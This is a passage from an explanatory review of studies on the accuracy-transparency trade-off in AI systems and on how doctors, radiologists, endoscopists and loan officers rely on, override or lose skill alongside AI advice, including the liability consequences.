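The researchers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match the performance of real systems. Jurors who took those levels as given could get an explanation in the stroke scenario only by accepting more wrong diagnoses. Their votes show what people want if the trade-off is that large, but an interpretable model sometimes loses no accuracy, as Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia models showed. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. Jurors heard from people close to patients' experience in the medical scenarios, including a patient waiting for a kidney, and from people who would use the system, such as recruiters, in the others. With so few jurors, some results were also unstable. The Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems for recruitment, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the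 middle one.

None of the scenarios involved finance, but a similar experiment included credit scoring. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people online to choose a system for an organization to use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The options were a fully transparent system that was right 75% of the time, a partly transparent one that was right 85%, and an opaque one that was right 95%.

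The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in credit scoring. Under the fitted model, about 41% of people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice would choose the opaque system in medicine, compared with 27% in credit scoring. About 26% would choose the fully transparent system in medicine, compared with 39% in credit scoring. In credit scoring, more people would choose the fully transparent system than the opaque one, even though the transparent system makes five times as many errors.

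This preference for accuracy in medicine is much weaker than the juries'. The medical task was to predict an eye disease, which is less urgent than a stroke, and participants spent about seven minutes on the study, compared with the juries' five days. The experimental conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People inclined to trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoyed exploring technology tended to choose transparency.

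### Turning down a free explanation

In all of these studies, people had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) let participants get explanations without giving anything up, and many still declined them. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that was issuing real $10,000 loans. If Chan randomly selected a participant's response, it determined what two actual borrowers received.

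*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which an AI model classified one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could follow the model and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. The planned sample was 2,500 people. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, half received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other half received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Some participants could choose whether to see the risk prediction, and most could choose whether to see an explanation of it. The most detailed explanation was a feature attribution that included the borrowers' race and gender.

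*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants in Chan's experiment chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. When Chan pointed out that the model could be checked for bias, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation (Altiorem gives 8.8). The gap nearly disappeared when he replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, and it also shrank when he presented the explanation as purely financial.

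Chan describes this as willful ignorance. People who don't look at the explanation can make the profitable decision with an easier conscience. If they learned that the model had penalized a borrower for being a woman, they would have to either knowingly profit from that or risk losing the bonus. The explanations did change behaviour when people saw them. By Altiorem's figures, those who learned that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, which implies an increase from about 18% to 26%.

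Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. In another part of the experiment, participants could pay one cent for every dollar they deducted from the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the prediction.

The participants were online volunteers with a dollar at stake, whereas loan officers have a career and fair-lending law to consider. The incentive also accounts for only a small part of the avoidance, since more than half of all participants declined the explanation. Some may have thought it would not help them.

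That belief can be a mistake, as Chan (2025) found in a second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations*. Chan planned to ask 1,000 people to predict whether a past loan applicant, whom an AI model had labelled high risk, had repaid. Participants said how much they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the label. They then received a private note saying that a two-year gap in the applicant's employment was due to training, not dismissal, and named a price again.

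An example with invented numbers shows why the note should raise the price. Suppose half of all high-risk labels result mainly from an employment gap and half from something else, such as debt. Applicants in the first group default 70% of the time, and those in the second default 60% of the time. Without the note, the best guess is "default" for both groups, which is right 65% of the time, so the explanation doesn't help. Now suppose the participant learns from the note that the gap was for training, and that applicants with such a gap default only 10% of the time if the gap was the reason for the label. Without the explanation, the average risk is 35%, so the best guess is "repaid", which is again right 65% of the time. With the explanation, the participant can guess "repaid" if the gap was the reason and "default" if it was not. These guesses are right 90% and 60% of the time, or 75% on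 average, so the explanation now improves accuracy by 10 percentage points.

The price people would pay for an explanation fell by 25.6% after they received the note. Everyone named a price without the note first, so fading curiosity could account for some of the fall. But the price rose by 23.7% when Chan guided participants through the reasoning, which suggests that most had not seen how to combine the note with the explanation. Loan officers often have soft information like that in the note, and so may underestimate how much an explanation would help them use it.

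### Time, targets and blame

Professionals may also accept a model's output because checking it takes time. Suppose a loan officer handles 40 applications a day and the model is wrong about four of them. A careful check takes 10 minutes and catches one error in four. Checking every file would take 6 hours and 40 minutes and correct one decision, and the officer might also wrongly change some decisions that the model got right. If a manager counts completed files but not corrected errors, the officer has little reason to check. Similarly, a hospital that wants AI to reduce its radiologists' reading workload, as it did in the MASAI trial, would lose much of the saving if the radiologists investigated every score. Some employers also press staff to follow the model, and people who perform worse on their own tend to defer to it more.

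People may check less when they can share responsibility with a machine. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,200 managers in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. The managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers described an AI agent as an employee. They also held individuals less accountable for errors, by 9 percentage points, and the AI more accountable, by 8 points. These managers were not making medical or lending decisions, but officials have shifted blame similarly in health care. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

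Legal liability could push doctors towards or away from following an AI system's advice. Malpractice law favours standard care, so some legal scholars expected it to discourage doctors from following nonstandard advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on US adults, who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

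Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, not lay juries. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

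| Who judged the doctor | Followed standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Followed nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

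All four groups thought it more reasonable to follow standard advice than to reject it. When the AI system recommended the nonstandard dose, participants in the original study slightly preferred the doctor who followed the advice, while the three later groups rated following and rejecting it about equally. Doctors therefore can't count on protecting themselves by rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard treatment.

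The ratings also show how much lower a doctor is rated for disagreeing with the system when the treatment stays the same. In the original study, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the system had recommended it and 4.55 if the system had recommended the other dose, a difference of 1.22. Among US adults in the later study, the difference was 0.42. Among German doctors it was 0.24, which was not statistically significant. The pressure to agree with AI may therefore be weaker than the original study suggested.

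In both versions where the doctor rejected the advice, the advice would have been right for the patient, so hindsight may have affected the ratings. The experiments also cover only cases where harm has already happened. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's total risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of blame, so a doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous should still reject it.

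Mock jurors have judged radiologists in a similar way. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) summarizes an experiment with two invented malpractice cases, one about a brain bleed and the other about lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient if the AI system had disagreed with the radiologist, compared with 50.0% if it had agreed. In the lung cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and 65.2%. When participants also learned how often the system wrongly cleared a scan, only 34.0% sided with the patient in the first case and 56.4% in the second. Telling people a system's error rate can therefore change how they assign blame, even without an explanation of the particular output.

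Fear of a lawsuit could also expose patients to more tests by lowering the risk at which doctors act. If it makes a missed cancer count as much as 18 false alarms instead of nine, the break-even threshold falls from 10% to about 5%, and a radiologist who would have dismissed an 8% risk has a reason to order more tests. Patients then bear the cost, discomfort and anxiety of the follow-up, one of the researchers says in Penn State's account of a later mock-juror study. Because a missed cancer is much more likely than an unnecessary test to lead to a lawsuit, liability gives doctors a stronger reason to follow a model's alarm than its all-clear.

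### Aversion to algorithms

Other research suggests that people are reluctant to rely on AI. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. "Algorithm appreciation" is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Tobia and colleagues cite evidence that aversion is particularly strong after people see an algorithm make a mistake. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people expect automated systems to be almost perfect, so errors damage their trust. They also describe an experiment in which people accepted a system's advice more often when they knew nothing about its accuracy than when they knew it was right 80% of the time.

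Opacity can also put people off. Nussberger and colleagues cite a study in which participants avoided an opaque system for recommending jokes, although they knew it outperformed people. In medical experiments published in 2019, Longoni and colleagues found that people were less willing to use care from an AI system than from an equally accurate human provider, partly because they expected the system to overlook what was unusual about them. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI to non-explainable AI.

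The survey of physicians is easy to reconcile with the juries, because it did not ask physicians to give up accuracy for explanations. In Nussberger and colleagues' studies, members of the public also rated explanations as important when getting them did not reduce accuracy. Doctors may still want reasons more than patients do, since they have to justify their decisions and answer for the results. But members of the public in Nussberger and colleagues' studies valued explanations about equally whether they imagined being the patient or the person responsible.

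Patients' resistance to medical AI is also compatible with the juries' votes. Longoni and colleagues compared AI with a human provider, while the jurors chose between three AI systems and could not opt for a doctor. Someone could prefer an opaque system to an explainable but less accurate one, and still prefer a doctor to both.

Experience may account for some of the remaining conflict. Jurors and survey participants read that a system was accurate, but they never saw it make a mistake. Doctors and lenders who use a model will eventually see it fail, but perhaps not for a long time, because a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening round and a loan can take months to default. People who rarely see a model's errors may keep relying on it, even if seeing more of them would make them averse to algorithms.

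Chan's results fit this account less well, because participants who declined an explanation gained no accuracy by doing so. People can accept opacity because it is convenient, and a more accurate interpretable model would not necessarily change their minds. It is also unclear how far any of these preferences apply to professionals, because none of these studies asked practising doctors or loan officers to choose, for their own cases, between an opaque model and a less accurate one they could understand. We therefore don't know how many of the 88% of physicians who preferred explainable AI would still want it if it meant missing more tumours.

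## What doctors do when the model is wrong

Doctors often follow wrong advice from an AI system, but they also follow wrong advice from people. In some tasks they improve on a poor recommendation, and in others they give a good one too little weight.

### Planted errors

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Diagnostic accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct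 advice among radiologists, and about 38 points lower among the other physicians.

Gaube and colleagues classed 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians as susceptible because they gave a wrong diagnosis in the only two cases where their advice was wrong. But radiologists got about half of these cases right, and if every radiologist had an even chance on each one, 25% would have got both wrong. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39%. The results are therefore weak evidence that some doctors are much more gullible than others.

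Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested doctors' use of a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

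*Trust or Verify* (2025), the trial's registration, describes how physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Those who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases for physicians given flawed recommendations, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

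These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors cut the share of correct top diagnoses in the other three cases from about 90% to 62%, so physicians still got most of them right. However, some physicians had not seen the bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

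Wrong information from any source might have this effect. Qazi and colleagues did not test how doctors respond to the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so their results can't show that doctors defer to AI in particular. Gaube and colleagues did compare sources, and their results suggest that wrong advice from a person does similar harm. The errors still matter to patients, and a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

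The trial also had no group working without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial in Pakistan, where physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. The physicians who received errors in half of their recommendations scored 73.3%, which is also well above 42.6%, though the cases in the two trials may have differed. In the Pakistan trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have missed or rejected some of its good advice.

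*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than with no AI. Trainees may be at particular risk. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast imaging simulation in which doctors in training chose the right management in 84.0% of readings when the AI's risk estimate was correct, and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Their accuracy in classifying the images fell mainly among those early in their training.

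### Learning from outcomes

Doctors might be able to catch a faulty model by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

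The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
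| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices helped make the false labels look true. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, entirely because fewer patients in the second group got the drug. The physician could notice this only by comparing the patients who received the drug, 70% of whom recovered in each group. Believing the label therefore led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

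The mistake was harder to spot in the second experiment. A physician who treated 23 of the "highly sensitive" patients would see about 16 recover, which looks like success. The physician could discover that the drug was useless only by comparing them with the seven untreated patients, of whom about five also recovered. Physicians who trusted the label more left fewer patients untreated, so they had fewer to compare against.

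In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than others did. This is another reason to measure reliance by what doctors do.

It is again unclear how much of the effect comes from AI, because Vinas and colleagues did not include a group with no labels or with labels from a human expert. In their earlier experiments, members of the public made the same mistake even though the researchers did not present the classification as the work of AI. The physicians had only the label to go on at first, so it was reasonable to start by following it. Nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests, and they knew nothing else about the patients. In a real clinic, doctors would know more about each patient but often wait much longer to learn the outcome.

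### Adapting poor advice in sepsis care

In other cases, doctors can do much better than the advice they receive. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treating sepsis must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

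The model divides a patient's stay into four-hour periods. For each one, it finds the 100 most similar periods in the records of past patients and groups them by the treatment doctors gave. It calculates the share of patients in each group who died in hospital and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices about fluid with three about vasopressors.

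The researchers first tested the model on records from 6,928 patients that they had not used to train it. They could not observe what would have happened if doctors had followed the model, so they gave more weight to periods in which the doctors' actual decisions matched its recommendations. Their score combined survival with changes in the severity of illness, and the model's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

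The model lost this advantage in complex cases. It scored 2.98 points below the clinicians for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points below them when the plausible treatments differed widely. Neither deficit was statistically significant, so the model may have been no worse than the clinicians. But its performance relative to theirs was significantly worse in both groups than in other cases. Severe illness alone did not have this effect. Among the sickest patients, the model's estimated advantage was 2.37 points, close to the overall figure.

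These estimates may be misleading because doctors tend to give stronger treatment to patients who look sicker, including in ways the records may not capture. A treatment can then appear dangerous because of who received it, just as asthma appeared protective in the pneumonia data.

228 US critical care physicians each decided how to treat four to six complex cases based on real patients. They chose from 14 to 16 options, which five sepsis experts had rated without seeing the model's output. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. Each physician worked without AI on one randomly chosen case and received one of three types of advice on the others.

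| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They did 9.2 points better than unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped. It does suggest that a model can be wrong most of the time without making doctors perform worse.

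The physicians who received a single recommendation overrode it in about 73% of decisions. The override identity implies that their choices in those cases were optimal roughly 33 percentage points more often than the model's. The knee MRI readers described earlier lowered accuracy by overriding their model, but that model was right 80% of the time.

Many of these overrides were small changes to the recommendation. Physicians tended to keep the recommended fluid plan and adjust the vasopressors. For example, if the model recommended less than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might accept the fluid and add one vasopressor, which moves the plan one step on the vasopressor scale.

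They were also selective, choosing a plan one step from the recommendation more often than unaided physicians when the advice was poor (38.8% of decisions versus 25.5%) and less often when it was good (21.3% versus 48.7%). The increase with poor advice was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between that change and the decrease with good advice was. When the advice was poor, plans one step from the recommendation were optimal much more often than plans further away.

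Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians reconsidered the case when the recommendation conflicted with their own view. A few comments support this. Seven physicians, five of whom had received a single recommendation, wrote that the AI made them think harder or reassess the patient. One felt "like someone else was watching over me". Several physicians who saw multiple options were confused when the options conflicted.

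The same physicians also sometimes relied too heavily on the advice. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Doctors can correct bad advice by adapting it only if a good answer is close to the bad one. That is plausible for a dose or a volume of fluid, but a doctor can't turn a wrong diagnosis into the right one by adjusting it slightly. This may partly explain why the sepsis physicians coped better than those in Qazi's 2025 trial, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. The sepsis result also comes from just six cases, which the researchers chose for their complexity.

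### Giving the model too little weight

Radiologists working with a real model's predictions tended to trust them too little, although experiments with planted errors can make doctors look too trusting. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not improve performance on average, but information about the patient's history did. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists, who gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own judgement.

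An AI's agreement with a doctor is stronger evidence when the two judgements are independent. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, then sees a faint shadow on the X-ray that raises the odds to four to one, or 80%. The AI also puts the odds at four to one. If the two judgements were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to one, or 94%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds little, and the probability may still be close to 80%. A radiologist who overlooks this will be too confident whenever the AI agrees.

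*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which participants also underweighted AI predictions, even though the AI was often more accurate than they were. This is consistent with the evidence of over-reliance, because a doctor who moves halfway towards every recommendation gives good advice too little weight but still makes mistakes when the advice is bad.

Martin (2026) also found small gains from AI in a newer analysis of the same radiologists, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. Martin compared their answers on 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib, with the consensus of five experts. Their accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more, as did those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy.

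The link with confidence makes sense, because to use advice well, people need to know when they are likely to be wrong. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more from AI. This is a correlation, so it does not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would produce the same gain.

### Radiologists in a working hospital system

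*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The scans were read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of a large academic health system. Between 2019 and 2022, the sites introduced an AI system that flags likely clots and highlights the suspicious area.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alarms in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned from patients' results that the alarms were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals and the fear of liability may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI.

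Without an independent diagnosis for each scan, the researchers can't tell how many of the extra agreements were correct. They can't work it out from the overall rate of diagnosis either. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting another 18% of its alarms would raise the share of scans with a diagnosed clot by about two percentage points. That share showed no clear change, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could easily hide such a rise.

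Over the whole period with AI, radiologists disagreed with about 16% of alarms but only about 3% of all-clears. Because the AI flagged so few scans, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans, so the higher rate for alarms does not necessarily mean radiologists trusted them less.

Radiologists also differed greatly from one another. Even after five years, some rejected half of the alarms and others almost none. On average, women rejected 11.6% and men 18.0%, while experience made no clear difference. The most resistant radiologists, at the 95th percentile, rejected about 65% of alarms at first, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. This does not look like steadily growing deference, though some radiologists saw few alarms, so their individual rates are unreliable.

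Patient outcomes offer only limited reassurance. Death rates were roughly the same before and after the AI was introduced, but the mix of patients changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of these repeat scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

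### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Gaube and colleagues suggested that doctors might rely less on bad advice if they received advice only when they asked for it. The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Their 20 hours of training did not fully protect them either, though the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped. In the sepsis experiment, physicians did best with a single recommendation, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to encourage independent thinking.

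A later trial had more success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, each with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. In both the control and treatment groups, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

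*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who received these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, but the trials used different models. The estimate is also imprecise, so the true effect could be almost negligible or large enough to cancel such a loss.

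The trial does not show which cue helped. The case-by-case rating probably helped more, because a general reminder of accuracy does not help a physician tell good recommendations from bad ones. The rating amounts to a second opinion from three other models. It may work better on planted errors than on natural ones, because there is no particular reason for other models to make a mistake that researchers inserted by hand. If all the models make the same mistake, the light could be green when the advice is wrong. The average score could also hide some harm, such as physicians rejecting correct advice because of a misleading red light.

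Another approach is to give doctors and AI different cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician Eric Topol call for a clear separation of roles in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). A hospital might, for example, let AI clear the most obviously normal scans and leave the rest to radiologists. Radiologists then couldn't misuse the AI's prediction on a scan, but they also wouldn't catch its mistakes on the scans it cleared. The safety of this approach would depend on how often the AI misses disease in those scans, which screening trials that track patient outcomes can help measure.

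### Loss of skill

Doctors can correct a model only if they keep the skill to do so. Most of the direct evidence on whether they do comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the live video. Doctors judge the quality of these examinations partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer.

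*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or the seasons could account for some of the drop.

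A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
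|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This range excludes a loss as large as the Polish study's adjusted estimate of 0.69, but it is consistent with a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%.

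Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. They also cite evidence that endoscopists move their eyes less across the screen when using AI, a habit that could carry over into unassisted examinations. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital whose software fails for a day, because its doctors, like the Polish endoscopists, would be working without software they otherwise use.

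The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists performed few examinations in the last phase, and one performed only 14.

Other results suggest that AI does not cause a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced, and the endoscopists who already found the most adenomas improved faster. But the study lasted three years, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained conventionally,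 but they studied only six people. None of these researchers randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI over a long period. Doing so would help separate the effect of the software from changes that would have happened anyway.

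## What lenders and investors do with a model's recommendation

A loan officer can have good reason to override a model that has only recorded data, because the officer can also talk to the applicant. Officers may also override it to meet a target or help someone they know. In field studies, people improved on lending models at some companies but not clearly at others. Choosing the right cases to override mattered more than overriding many.

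### Officers compared with models

When loan officers and models work separately, the models make better use of recorded data. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a small-business lender and had access to all the demographic and accounting data its officers had. Liu separated the part of the officers' decisions that these data explained from the part that came from soft information, or hard-to-record knowledge about a borrower, such as reputation or family support. A machine learning model processed the recorded data substantially better than the officers did. The officers used only a few of the variables that were useful to the model, and concentrated on conspicuous ones such as large jumps in cash flow.

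However, the officers also used those conspicuous signals to decide where to look for soft information. A jump in cash flow might come from a new customer or from selling equipment, and an officer can ask which. The model's advantage over the officers on recorded data may therefore overstate its advantage on the whole decision.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared human and automated underwriting of car loans in *Rise of the Machines* (2025). CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* describes it as a randomized experiment with 2 million applications across 40 states. Automated underwriting earned 10.2% more profit, according to Scienaptic AI, a company that sells lending software. Chen and colleagues cite two reasons for the gap. Human underwriters had an incentive to underprice loans to win business, and they were worse at processing recorded data in complex cases. A lender might fix the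 first problem by changing how it pays its staff.

These comparisons don't show what happens when an officer sees the model's recommendation and can change it.

### A lender whose officers often override its model

The Chinese company that Chen and colleagues studied has tried several ways of using a model to decide loan applications. From 2021 to mid-2023, the model decided every application. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could not charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the model rejected so many applicants that it held back the company's growth. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer reads the model's report, which draws on more than 20,000 variables, and then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

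The data cover 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the model.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, although it suggested terms for them anyway. Officers did not necessarily override 61% of all its recommendations, because the data exclude applications that both the model and the officer rejected. If, for every 100 loans they approved, officers also agreed with 200 of the model's refusals, they overrode its yes-or-no advice in 61 of 300 cases, or about 20%. Still, officers who change the size, price and length of loans this much are not deferring to the model.

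To measure the value of these changes, Chen and colleagues compare each loan's actual profit with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. In their worked example, the model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, but the officer granted 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and Chen and colleagues assume the borrower would have drawn 50,000 yuan under the model's limit. The officer's loan earned 5,933 yuan, compared with an estimated 3,491 yuan on the model's terms, because its larger size more than made up for the lower rate. The officer's changes therefore added profit equal to 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

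The average effect of officers' changes on profit differs between versions of the paper. In the December 2025 draft, the changes lowered profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount borrowed, although the median was close to zero and the changes helped in 52% of cases. If a helpful change added 3% on average, a harmful one must have cost about 4.3%. In an April 2026 revision, the changes raised profit by an average of 0.2% and reduced it in about 43% of cases.

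The two versions make different assumptions about loans the model would have refused. The December draft calculates the model's profit on these loans at the interest rate the model recommended. The revision assumes the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. The revised assumption lowers the model's average rate from 18.15% to 16.39%, which makes its recommendations look less profitable and probably explains much of the change in sign. The average effect is therefore best treated as close to zero.

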